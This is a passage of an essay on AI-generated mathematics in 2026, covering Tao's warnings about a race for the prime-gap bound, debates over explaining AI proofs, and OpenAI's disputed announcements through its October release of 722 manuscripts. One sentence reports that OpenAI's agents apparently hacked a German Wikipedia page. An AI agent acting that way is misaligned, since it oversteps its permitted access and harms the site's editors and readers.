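In the imagined version, mathematicians regard the problem as saturated, meaning that any further progress would take enormous amounts of computing. Hardly anyone is willing or able to digest the AI-generated arguments, so nobody writes them up properly and they never reach a lecture course or a textbook. (The sandwich shop is a mistake, Tao's or 梦晨's. Zhang did once work in one, but he had been teaching at the University of New Hampshire since 1999.)

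Tao's thought experiment isn't evidence, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the people who understood Maynard's idea would be too afraid of setting off another race to publish it. Every known proof of a bound in the hundreds uses Maynard's weights, so the companies' proofs would presumably have contained his idea in some form. In the story, people extract it in about 2010, three years before Maynard found it in reality. If they had published it then, Tao's imagined world would have been ahead of ours.

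The slower work of 2013 and 2014 produced methods that mathematicians still use. According to 梦晨, Maynard's sieve is now a standard method taught in advanced courses, and number theorists have applied it to many other questions. The proofs of the bounds 240, 212, 186 and 182 all start from his weights, and Stadlmann and OpenAI's model both used Polymath's epsilon trick. Zhang himself had relied on older work by Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec that had gone out of fashion, which he could do because they had written it up. AI models depend on the same literature, so AI companies would eventually suffer too if people stopped writing it.

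Without the story, Tao's argument has four premises:

1. The bound is a proxy. Mathematicians care about it mainly because lowering it has usually required a method they could use elsewhere.
2. An AI company can lower the bound without anyone coming to understand how.
3. Once the bound is low, few people will do the slow work of explaining it.
4. People with promising ideas will keep them private, because a company could use them to take the record first.

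The first two are an application of Goodhart's law, which Tao cited: a measure that people start to optimise stops being a good measure.

### What the number measures

The events of that week support the first premise well. Stadlmann lowered the bound by 6 by combining two kinds of estimate in a new way. Axiom then lowered it by another 28, mostly by choosing better parameters for her method. Judging the two papers by the bound alone would suggest that Axiom contributed more than four times as much as Stadlmann, but Axiom credits her with the analytic ideas.

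The number still carries some information. Getting from 45 shifts to 40 took a new construction, and a bound of 186 was a fair sign that OpenAI had one. In 2013 the number also attracted people, including Tao. He now describes the rush of those first weeks as an early omen of AI benchmark culture, but it led to the Polymath project, where participants had to explain their improvements so that others could use them.

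Stadlmann presented the bound of 240 as only part of what her method could do. The companies could therefore argue that improving it took nothing from mathematics, since anyone can still develop her general theory.

That is true of the mathematics, but her incentives have changed. Before 3 September, a fuller version of her paper would have set a new record. Now it would have to get below 182, and the mathematicians in Kowal's article thought her method might have got her close to 212. She can still publish the general theory, and specialists will probably read it, but it won't set a record. Her case will test whether a good method can attract attention without one.

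### Who explains the proof

The second premise is false if it means that a race leaves nothing people can learn from. The companies in Tao's story leave no readable papers, but OpenAI and Axiom both published papers, and OpenAI's was two days old when he wrote the story. The main new step in the proof of 186, which splits p³ between two sets of divisors, takes about a dozen lines.

But publishing a paper may not be enough. Ten days later, in a guest post on Tao's blog titled *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argued that readers don't automatically understand an idea once it is written down. The discoverer has to work hard to explain it, and other people then have to reconstruct it for themselves. Programmers use "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof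 of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about how addition and multiplication interact. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but says it has still had little of the impact one would hope for because the wider community has not been able to understand it.

Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. He calls much of what they write "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is cryptic, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. He adds that human work often goes through the same stage, but that mathematicians try not to leave it in that state.

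The proof of 186 partly fits this description, though the hurried papers by Stadlmann and Axiom show that AI is not the only source of rough work. OpenAI had less of an excuse, because it apparently had a few days before the launch to improve the explanation, and its model wrote more clearly the next day when a mathematician asked.

Cohn also describes publishing open problems as a kind of bargain. Mathematicians share lists of problems to invite others to work on them, even though someone else may solve one they wanted for themselves. In return for this guidance, whoever solves a problem helps others understand the solution and suggests new problems where possible. Cohn had tried for years to solve the problem of how to pack spheres most densely in eight dimensions, which Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. He counts her success as a gain for him too, because it opened up work he could contribute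 to.

OpenAI benefited from this kind of guidance, since Astra's proof carries out a suggestion that Polymath made in 2014. By Cohn's standard, the company owed number theorists a good explanation in return. It gave them only a partial one and named nobody who could answer questions about it.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) draw a related distinction in an essay about the Navier–Stokes announcement. They separate logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, from which mathematicians can learn why a theorem is true. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without understanding its main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede also warn that an inspiring argument with gaps can block a subject, because others don't know whether to build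 on it or repair it. The Lean work on 186 helps protect against this problem, even for people who find the proof unpleasant to read.

The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) sets a more practical standard in *This is normal bad work*. She writes that anyone who proves a theorem must at least say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an important idea was badly explained the first time, she adds, whoever uses it next has to explain it better. OpenAI's paper meets the first requirement reasonably well, and its corrections to Stadlmann's 2025 argument partly meet the second.

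The companies' defenders can also say that an answer helps people find an explanation. Someone who knows that 40 shifts are enough can look for a simpler proof without worrying that none exists for that number. They also know which estimates and what sort of region are sufficient. Something similar happened in 2013, when Maynard found a simpler route to bounded gaps within months of Zhang's proof.

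Cohn would answer that mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, though he expects this to change. Maynard won a great deal of credit for his new route, but it also gave a much lower bound and worked for longer runs of primes, so his case doesn't settle the matter. Someone who only made the proof of 186 pleasant to read would get far less credit. The third premise is therefore plausible, but it is a prediction about what people will do over several years, and the proofs of 186 and 182 date only from September 2026.

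Many mathematicians shared the worry about explanation. On 11 September, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself and Maynard, in a post titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The declaration doesn't mention prime gaps, and the 186 paper is better than this description, at least in citing earlier work.

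### Rumours and secrecy

In his post of 8 September, Tao wrote that AI had made finding a good problem the scarce part of mathematics. He said that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the original project had reached its potential. People might then stop sharing promising directions, which he thought would reverse centuries of open science. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) spread the warning beyond mathematics by quoting it on his blog, together with Tao's remark that people were mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion".

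The prime gap case is weak evidence for the part of Tao's argument about rumours. The August rumour was about a company's result, and there is no known evidence that OpenAI chose the problem because it had heard about Stadlmann's work. Axiom did move quickly to improve on her work, but it was responding to a public preprint. Tao may have been thinking mainly of Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI announced that result the same day.

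The rumour did not make Stadlmann more secretive either, and seems to have made her publish sooner, as you would expect from someone with a finished proof. But a mathematician with a promising method and no theorem yet, who had watched Axiom take most of the easy improvements in three days, might reasonably say nothing at conferences until she had got everything she could out of the method herself. The case gives mathematicians a new reason for secrecy, but contains no example of anyone who acted on it.

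Mathematicians also kept work secret before AI. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told almost nobody, partly because the attention would have distracted him. But a number theorist who mentioned a half-finished idea in 2013 risked losing it to a few other specialists, who would need weeks or months to develop it and might well offer to collaborate. In 2026, competitors include companies with large computing clusters.

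It also includes anyone with access to the right model. OpenAI released Astra on the day it announced the result, and by the next day a mathematician had used it to beat the company's bound. This is a good reply to the fear that only companies will be able to work on such problems. Cost may not be much of a barrier either, at least for some problems. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of its August results at under $2,000 each (Scientific American gave $2,000 as the total for all ten). In Tao's scenario, by contrast, companies spend millions, which is why mathematicians can't continue the work once the companies leave.

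Wide access to models makes secrecy worse, though, because an author has more reason to keep a new idea quiet if thousands of people can try it within a day of hearing about it. Keeping models from the public would be a poor solution, since it would protect authors from everyone except the AI companies.

Tao's complaint about failed attempts is easier to act on. He wrote that nobody can tell which problems AI can solve, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because companies don't publish their negative results. Mathematicians rely on knowing the limits of their methods. For example, once Polymath proved that Maynard's original setup could not handle 50 shifts, people could stop trying to make it do so. A supervisor choosing a problem for a doctoral student now also needs to know whether a model is likely to solve it next month. OpenAI could publish a list of Astra's failed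 attempts without revealing how the model works.

### A contest for insights

Tao does not object to AI in mathematics as such. In June, according to Willison, he was looking forward to "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines would split up a problem, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. 梦晨 reports that in his posts of 5 September he blamed deliberate choices by companies, such as not working with experts in the field and not submitting papers for peer review. He thought such choices had been fairly harmless in 2025, when the tools could not yet solve whole problems on their own.

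Tao's example of a better approach is the work on problem 1026 from a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The problem is, roughly, to find how large a total you can guarantee by picking terms from a list of numbers so that they only rise or only fall. Tao wrote that people collaborated on it using AI and came away with both a solution and a better understanding of the subject. This shows that the harm isn't inevitable, but the same approach may not work for a record that several companies want at once, since Erdős's question had no well-known number to compete over.

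In August, at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao had suggested a more drastic remedy, that mathematicians might declare some classes of problem off limits to automated solvers and keep them for training students and other uses. He admitted that this would be hard to enforce, but said that social pressure does fairly well at stopping people from spoiling the endings of films. Prime gaps would have been difficult to protect because a mathematician prompted the model that produced 182, so an agreement among companies would not have been enough.

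A contest for insights avoids the need for a ban, but it is harder to judge than a race for records. Anyone can see that 186 is less than 212, and a computer can check most of the proof. Experts may take years to agree on whether an idea is new and useful, and no program can certify it. If companies used a quick substitute, such as the number of later papers that cite an idea, they would soon start optimising that instead.

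Still, they could adopt part of the proposal immediately by announcing the idea along with the number. By October, Tao was calling for AI that sustains mathematical understanding and the community that depends on it (*Math 2.0*, 2026). In its launch announcement on 3 September, OpenAI gave only the bound. It could also have described Astra's way of splitting p³, which other number theorists might be able to use.

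## How the case compares with OpenAI's other disputed mathematics announcements

For more than a year before September 2026, OpenAI had been using mathematics to show what its models could do. Three earlier announcements had led to complaints about timing, novelty and credit. Two larger disputes followed within five weeks of the prime gap result.

### The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly two-day contest for school pupils. It said the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company and agreed on 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the solutions but said it would not release a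 model this good at mathematics for several months.

Critics complained that OpenAI had taken attention away from the pupils, though few doubted the proofs. According to second-hand accounts from that weekend, the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, and one coordinator said that the jury and markers generally found the announcement "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. OpenAI had not joined the organisers' scheme for testing AI models, so the two sides may have been describing different requests.

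Google DeepMind had joined that scheme. Two days later it announced that its model had also solved five problems, as marked by the official coordinators, and said it had waited so that the students could be recognized first. OpenAI's score has not been overturned, but it was never official. Tao declined to comment on competition results from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance. He made much the same point in September 2026 when he complained about unpublished failures.

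The harm was limited because pupils keep their medals whatever a model can do. But a lower number replaces a record such as Stadlmann's.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

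Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, acknowledged that the solutions were already in the literature but said that finding them was hard and useful. Weil deleted his post.

Bubeck had a point, because old papers often use different terms for the same problem, and a solution that nobody can find is of little use. A few days earlier, he had accurately described a similar case as a literature search that turned up a twenty-year-old proof. Weil presented this kind of result as a discovery.

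The same objection does not apply to the bound of 186, which no one had proved before. But people connected with OpenAI again gave an oversimplified account of the mathematics. Weijie Su, for example, left out Stadlmann's bound.

That autumn some people working on the Erdős problems already felt the pressure that Stadlmann would feel a year later. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a contributor named van Doorn, who fitted his research around a day job. He thought he was still better at mathematics than an AI but didn't know how long that would last. He recalled thinking that if he wanted to finish his projects and have them be his own, "now is the time." In October 2025 he began posting about Problem 1102, a question from 1981 about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, and in early November he shared progress he had made without AI.

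### The unit-distance result as a contrast

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of another Erdős conjecture, this time after having outside mathematicians check the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the maximum growing no faster than n to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. The disproof means that, for some fixed power above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points in which the number of pairs exceeds n to that power.

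OpenAI's model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, with symmetries that produce many equal distances, then mapped it down to the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and several other mathematicians to verify the argument. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) therefore reported the company's claim together with the news that external mathematicians had reviewed it. Sawin soon found a better arrangement.

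Mathematicians also put the result to use quickly. By August OpenAI could list five later papers that drew on it, including one in which Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues showed that another well-known conjecture, on sums and products, fails for the real numbers. This is good evidence that mathematicians can absorb an AI proof. It probably helped that leading specialists had understood the argument before the public heard of it, and that nobody was competing with them.

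OpenAI had time to do the same with prime gaps, if the 30 August date on its paper is right. Several specialists could have read the paper before the launch, and one of them might have put the company in touch with Stadlmann.

Private checking, though, lets a few people know about a result before everyone else, which can start rumours in a small field.

### The ten proofs of August 2026

At the start of August OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a month before it released the model. The results ranged from lattice cryptography to the theory of infinite groups. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates the cost of all ten at $2,000, based on the public token prices of the company's older model GPT-5.6 Sol. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra formalized each argument in Lean.

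Within days, mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting proofs used recent ideas without properly crediting them. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes both cases.

One of Astra's proofs lowered the best known upper limit on how densely equal balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. He accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others" and thought this pointed to research misconduct.

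The other proof shows that not every group is sofic, settling a question mathematicians had long wondered about. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as you like. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the result until he studied it as he would a human paper. He and some colleagues found that its key step combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

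Miller objected to the paper itself, because a reader would have taken his argument for Astra's. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and instead blamed what he called "the big PR machine". The original press release said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The papers of 2016 and 2019 don't strictly contradict this, because neither settled the main question, but they show that people were getting closer.

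OpenAI changed the wording. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. None of the reported objections was about the correctness of the proofs.

Miller's charge of plagiarism is harder to judge than one against a human author, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra learned his argument from its training data or worked it out independently. The answer makes little difference to the question of credit, since authors should cite earlier work either way, and the people who prepared the manuscripts could have searched for the earlier paper.

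A month later, OpenAI cited earlier work much more carefully in the prime gap paper. The launch announcement improved less, because its sentence about long gaps was as easy to misread as the earlier one about a decade without progress.

OpenAI also left out how many problems Astra had tried. An unconfirmed rumour put the number at about 500, but even if that were right, the success rate would be unknown, because OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and Astra may have solved others. The $2,000 apparently covers only the successful attempts, so the cost of the whole search is also unknown. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi concluded that Astra could do real mathematics but that the size of its lead over the public models was unknown, and outsiders could hardly have concluded more without a count of failures.

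### The Navier–Stokes announcement of 8 September

Five days after the prime gap result, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. Can a flow that starts smoothly reach infinite speed in a finite time? The official statement has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that this never happens when there is no outside force. C and D ask for an example where it does happen, and allow a smooth force. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave a proof of C and D, with a Lean formalization.

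#### The work that came before

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a singularity from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations (the equations above with ν = 0). The force in each layer is smooth, but the sum of the forces is not, and the prize problem requires a smooth force.

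Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, set out to make the force smooth. They worked privately, without an agreement between their employers, and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. After nearly a year of slow progress, they solved the Euler case on 15 August 2026, and Lean verified the proof a week later. They then began turning the model's nearly unreadable proof into a paper.

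OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set a new internal model, which it had begun training four days earlier, to work on all the open ones. About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first settled the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, while Live Science reports that the company said a customer would have paid $15 million.

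#### Buckmaster's accusation and OpenAI's answer

After Buckmaster and Alpöge learned that news of their work had reached OpenAI, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there on 3 September, the day of the Astra launch. He spoke to Bubeck and a colleague three days later. Just before midnight on 7 September, he released the pair's results with an account of those conversations. He apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop" and said that outside pressure had forced them to publish early. OpenAI made its announcement the next morning.

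He said in his statement that OpenAI had started on the problem only after hearing about the pair's work, and that it had chosen the route through a smooth force, which almost nobody else was using. He also said that he had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, but got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the new model on them.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* also reports his allegation that Bubeck wanted Alpöge excluded as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

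OpenAI agreed that a rumour had prompted its effort. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and Bubeck told Scientific American that OpenAI had not used their prompts or proofs. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It said it had approached the pair offering to publish together and recognise their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It gave them priority for the Euler equations with a force and said it would not claim the prize.

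News reports sometimes overstated the accusation. Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the two mathematicians had accused OpenAI of going through their user logs to steal their work. Buckmaster had said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

The mathematics is some evidence for OpenAI. Its result on the Euler equations needs no outside force. That makes it stronger than the pair's result, which allows a smooth force, since a force of zero is smooth. Copying their proof would not have produced it. The choice of a smooth force is also less suspicious than it looks, because two of the four official versions of the problem allow one and OpenAI tried all four. This does not answer the question about training data, which only OpenAI could investigate.

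OpenAI's announcement also gave incomplete credit. It named Buckmaster and Alpöge but not Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose work both teams relied on heavily, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

In both September cases, a rumour led people to publish before they were ready. Stadlmann reportedly heard about a company's result and hurried out her own. In the Navier–Stokes case, the company heard about the mathematicians' result and spent millions of dollars looking for its own, and the mathematicians then hurried to publish. The Navier–Stokes case is much better evidence for the warning about rumours that Tao posted that day. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone's AI agents to find it.

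#### Why Science News wrote of "another" controversy

The dispute over prime gaps began first, but Navier–Stokes got far more attention. Readers had been hearing about Buckmaster for three days when Mackenzie's article on Stadlmann appeared in Science News on 11 September, so "another controversy" most naturally refers to the Buckmaster dispute. OpenAI had other bad press that week. Forlini's summary of 10 September also covers her own findings about Astra's changing benchmark scores and a report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German Wikipedia page, but it doesn't mention prime gaps.

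### What the advisory group asked for

After the Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred an independent group, and OpenAI agreed. The group is called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) and has technical support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI lists nine members, including Gowers, who had helped check the unit-distance proof, and the physicist Edward Witten.

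Some mathematicians suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. Another member, the Fields medallist Hairer (2026), replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid, that nobody else takes part in their discussions, and that, apart from ordinary confidentiality, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had now solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It had not yet published the solutions, so mathematicians working on open problems had to guess whether theirs were among them. This made the advisory group's task urgent, because the uncertainty that one rumour had created for a small field in the prime gap case now affected most of mathematics.

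AGMAI asked mathematicians what to do and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, opens with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group feared that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". For labs that continue anyway, it set out how to release proofs that nobody yet understands. They should:

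- search the literature and cite whoever first published each idea, even if the model found it independently;
- rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction;
- use a repository that no AI lab controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof where possible, and otherwise say clearly what remains unchecked;
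- explain how they chose the problem and, for a batch of results, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

The group also asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible, to fund work on understanding those results without directing that work, and not to use theorems to market their models.

AGMAI wrote these requests for later releases, but they are also useful for judging the prime gap paper. OpenAI did well on citations, formalization and summarizing the reasoning. It fell short on reporting prompts, cost and failures, on its choice of repository, on marketing, and probably on speed.

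Several requests closely match earlier complaints. The requested rule on independently discovered ideas would have covered Miller's 2016 argument, and a count of failures would have replaced the rumour about 500 problems.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October, a week after the recommendations, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and a result took on average as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The papers included advances related to three of the five Millennium problems still open at the time. One of them enlarged the known region in which the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros.

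OpenAI had disclosed much more than it did for prime gaps. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that OpenAI had drawn on AGMAI's advice and was still looking for a repository run by the mathematical community. OpenAI kept earlier versions public, gave every paper its own citation details and promised money for workshops. But it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and many papers had no Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of those papers could have problems.

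OpenAI refused AGMAI's main request. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had to keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. That is a reason to test the models, but OpenAI could test them without using famous open problems.

#### Three withdrawals

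OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two depended on its construction. The title of one withdrawn paper, on a question in algebraic geometry, includes the date 18 September, so OpenAI seems to have had it for more than two weeks before releasing it without noticing the mistake. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this kind of error, so these papers presumably had none.

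Three papers out of 722 is a low rate, and OpenAI corrected the record quickly. But specialists cannot read hundreds of papers in one day, so that rate is weak evidence of how many other mistakes remained.

#### The response of the Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics opposed the entire release of over 700 files in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise. It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post.

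The association was right that OpenAI had refused the request AGMAI put first. It was less fair to say that OpenAI had shown "total disregard" for scientific norms, because AGMAI had also asked labs to release significant results promptly, and OpenAI had followed several of AGMAI's more detailed recommendations, including the one about failed attempts. The model had produced the proofs by 6 October, and keeping them secret would have left mathematicians working on problems that OpenAI had solved, which is what theHigherGeometer had complained about in August.

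A few days later, Huiberts made more specific criticisms: the papers lacked proper attribution, OpenAI had split its results across too many files, and it had not included the code it had promised for some of them. She also said that ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published. She thought it looked bad for a company that sells scientific software to scoop its customers, even without any suspicion of theft.

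This is close to what happened to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were paying to use Codex. Nothing suggests that Stadlmann was in that position, since she reportedly used no AI tools.

### The cases side by side

| Announcement | Correctness | Novelty | Credit | Timing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Little doubt, but the company chose the graders | None expected from contest problems | No dispute | Too soon for the organisers, by critics' accounts | Solutions public, method not |
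| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | The published solutions stand | None | Weil's post credited GPT-5 with other people's proofs | No dispute | Post left out that GPT-5 had found existing papers |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Outside experts checked it first | New | No known dispute | No known dispute | Experts saw the proof before release |
| Ten proofs, August 2026 | Lean certificates, no reported error | New theorems that used recent ideas | Miller's 2016 argument uncited | Published before the model's release | Token cost given, failures not |
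| Prime gaps, 3 September 2026 | Lean check with stated assumptions | New bound and new construction | Stadlmann cited in the paper, but only in a footnote on the launch page | Apparently held for the launch | No prompts, cost or failures |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September 2026 | Lean formalization | New theorem in a line of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Those two missing from the announcement, and a dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge | Begun after a rumour about their work | Hours, agents and tokens given, model private |
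| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Three withdrawn within a day | Users had already found some results, according to Huiberts | Poor attribution, according to Huiberts | A week after AGMAI's requests | Number of attempts and average computing given, model private |

The most common complaints in these episodes were about credit and what OpenAI left out. Nobody found a serious mathematical error except in the three withdrawn papers.

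### What was new in the prime gap case

In the prime gap dispute, the public could use a single number to compare a mathematician with two companies in the same week. None of OpenAI's earlier disputes had involved someone who had just published on the same question. Stadlmann had been trying to lower the bound further herself, whereas Miller, who lost credit for an argument, was not trying to finish the theorem that Astra proved.

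The complaints about timing also differed, since critics thought OpenAI had announced its Olympiad result too early in 2025 and its prime gap result too late. It seems to have chosen both dates mainly to suit itself, but a general rule that companies should publish earlier, or one that they should publish later, would have resolved only one of the complaints.

One difference in OpenAI's favour is that outsiders such as Romyar Sharifi could immediately build on the prime gap proof with the same model, which nobody outside the company could do with the models behind the Olympiad result, Navier–Stokes or the October papers. AGMAI's main objection was that labs were doing research with tools nobody else could use, so it applied to the prime gap result only until launch day.

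### What recurred

OpenAI's publicity was repeatedly less careful than its technical work. The company's mathematicians knew that GPT-5 had searched the literature, that the soficity proof built on two recent papers and that Stadlmann had reached 240. Each fact was then left out of a post on X, a press release or an employee's celebration. Most readers do not check the source, where they could have found the more modest version in each case.

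OpenAI also kept choosing which successes to show. It didn't say how many problems it had tried before the ten proofs or the prime gap result, and it gave a figure only in October, after AGMAI had asked for one. Together with the changed press release in August, this suggests that specific public requests influence the company, at least when they are easy to meet. It would not, however, stop testing unreleased models on open problems.

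The October figures don't fill the gap for prime gaps, because they describe a different model.
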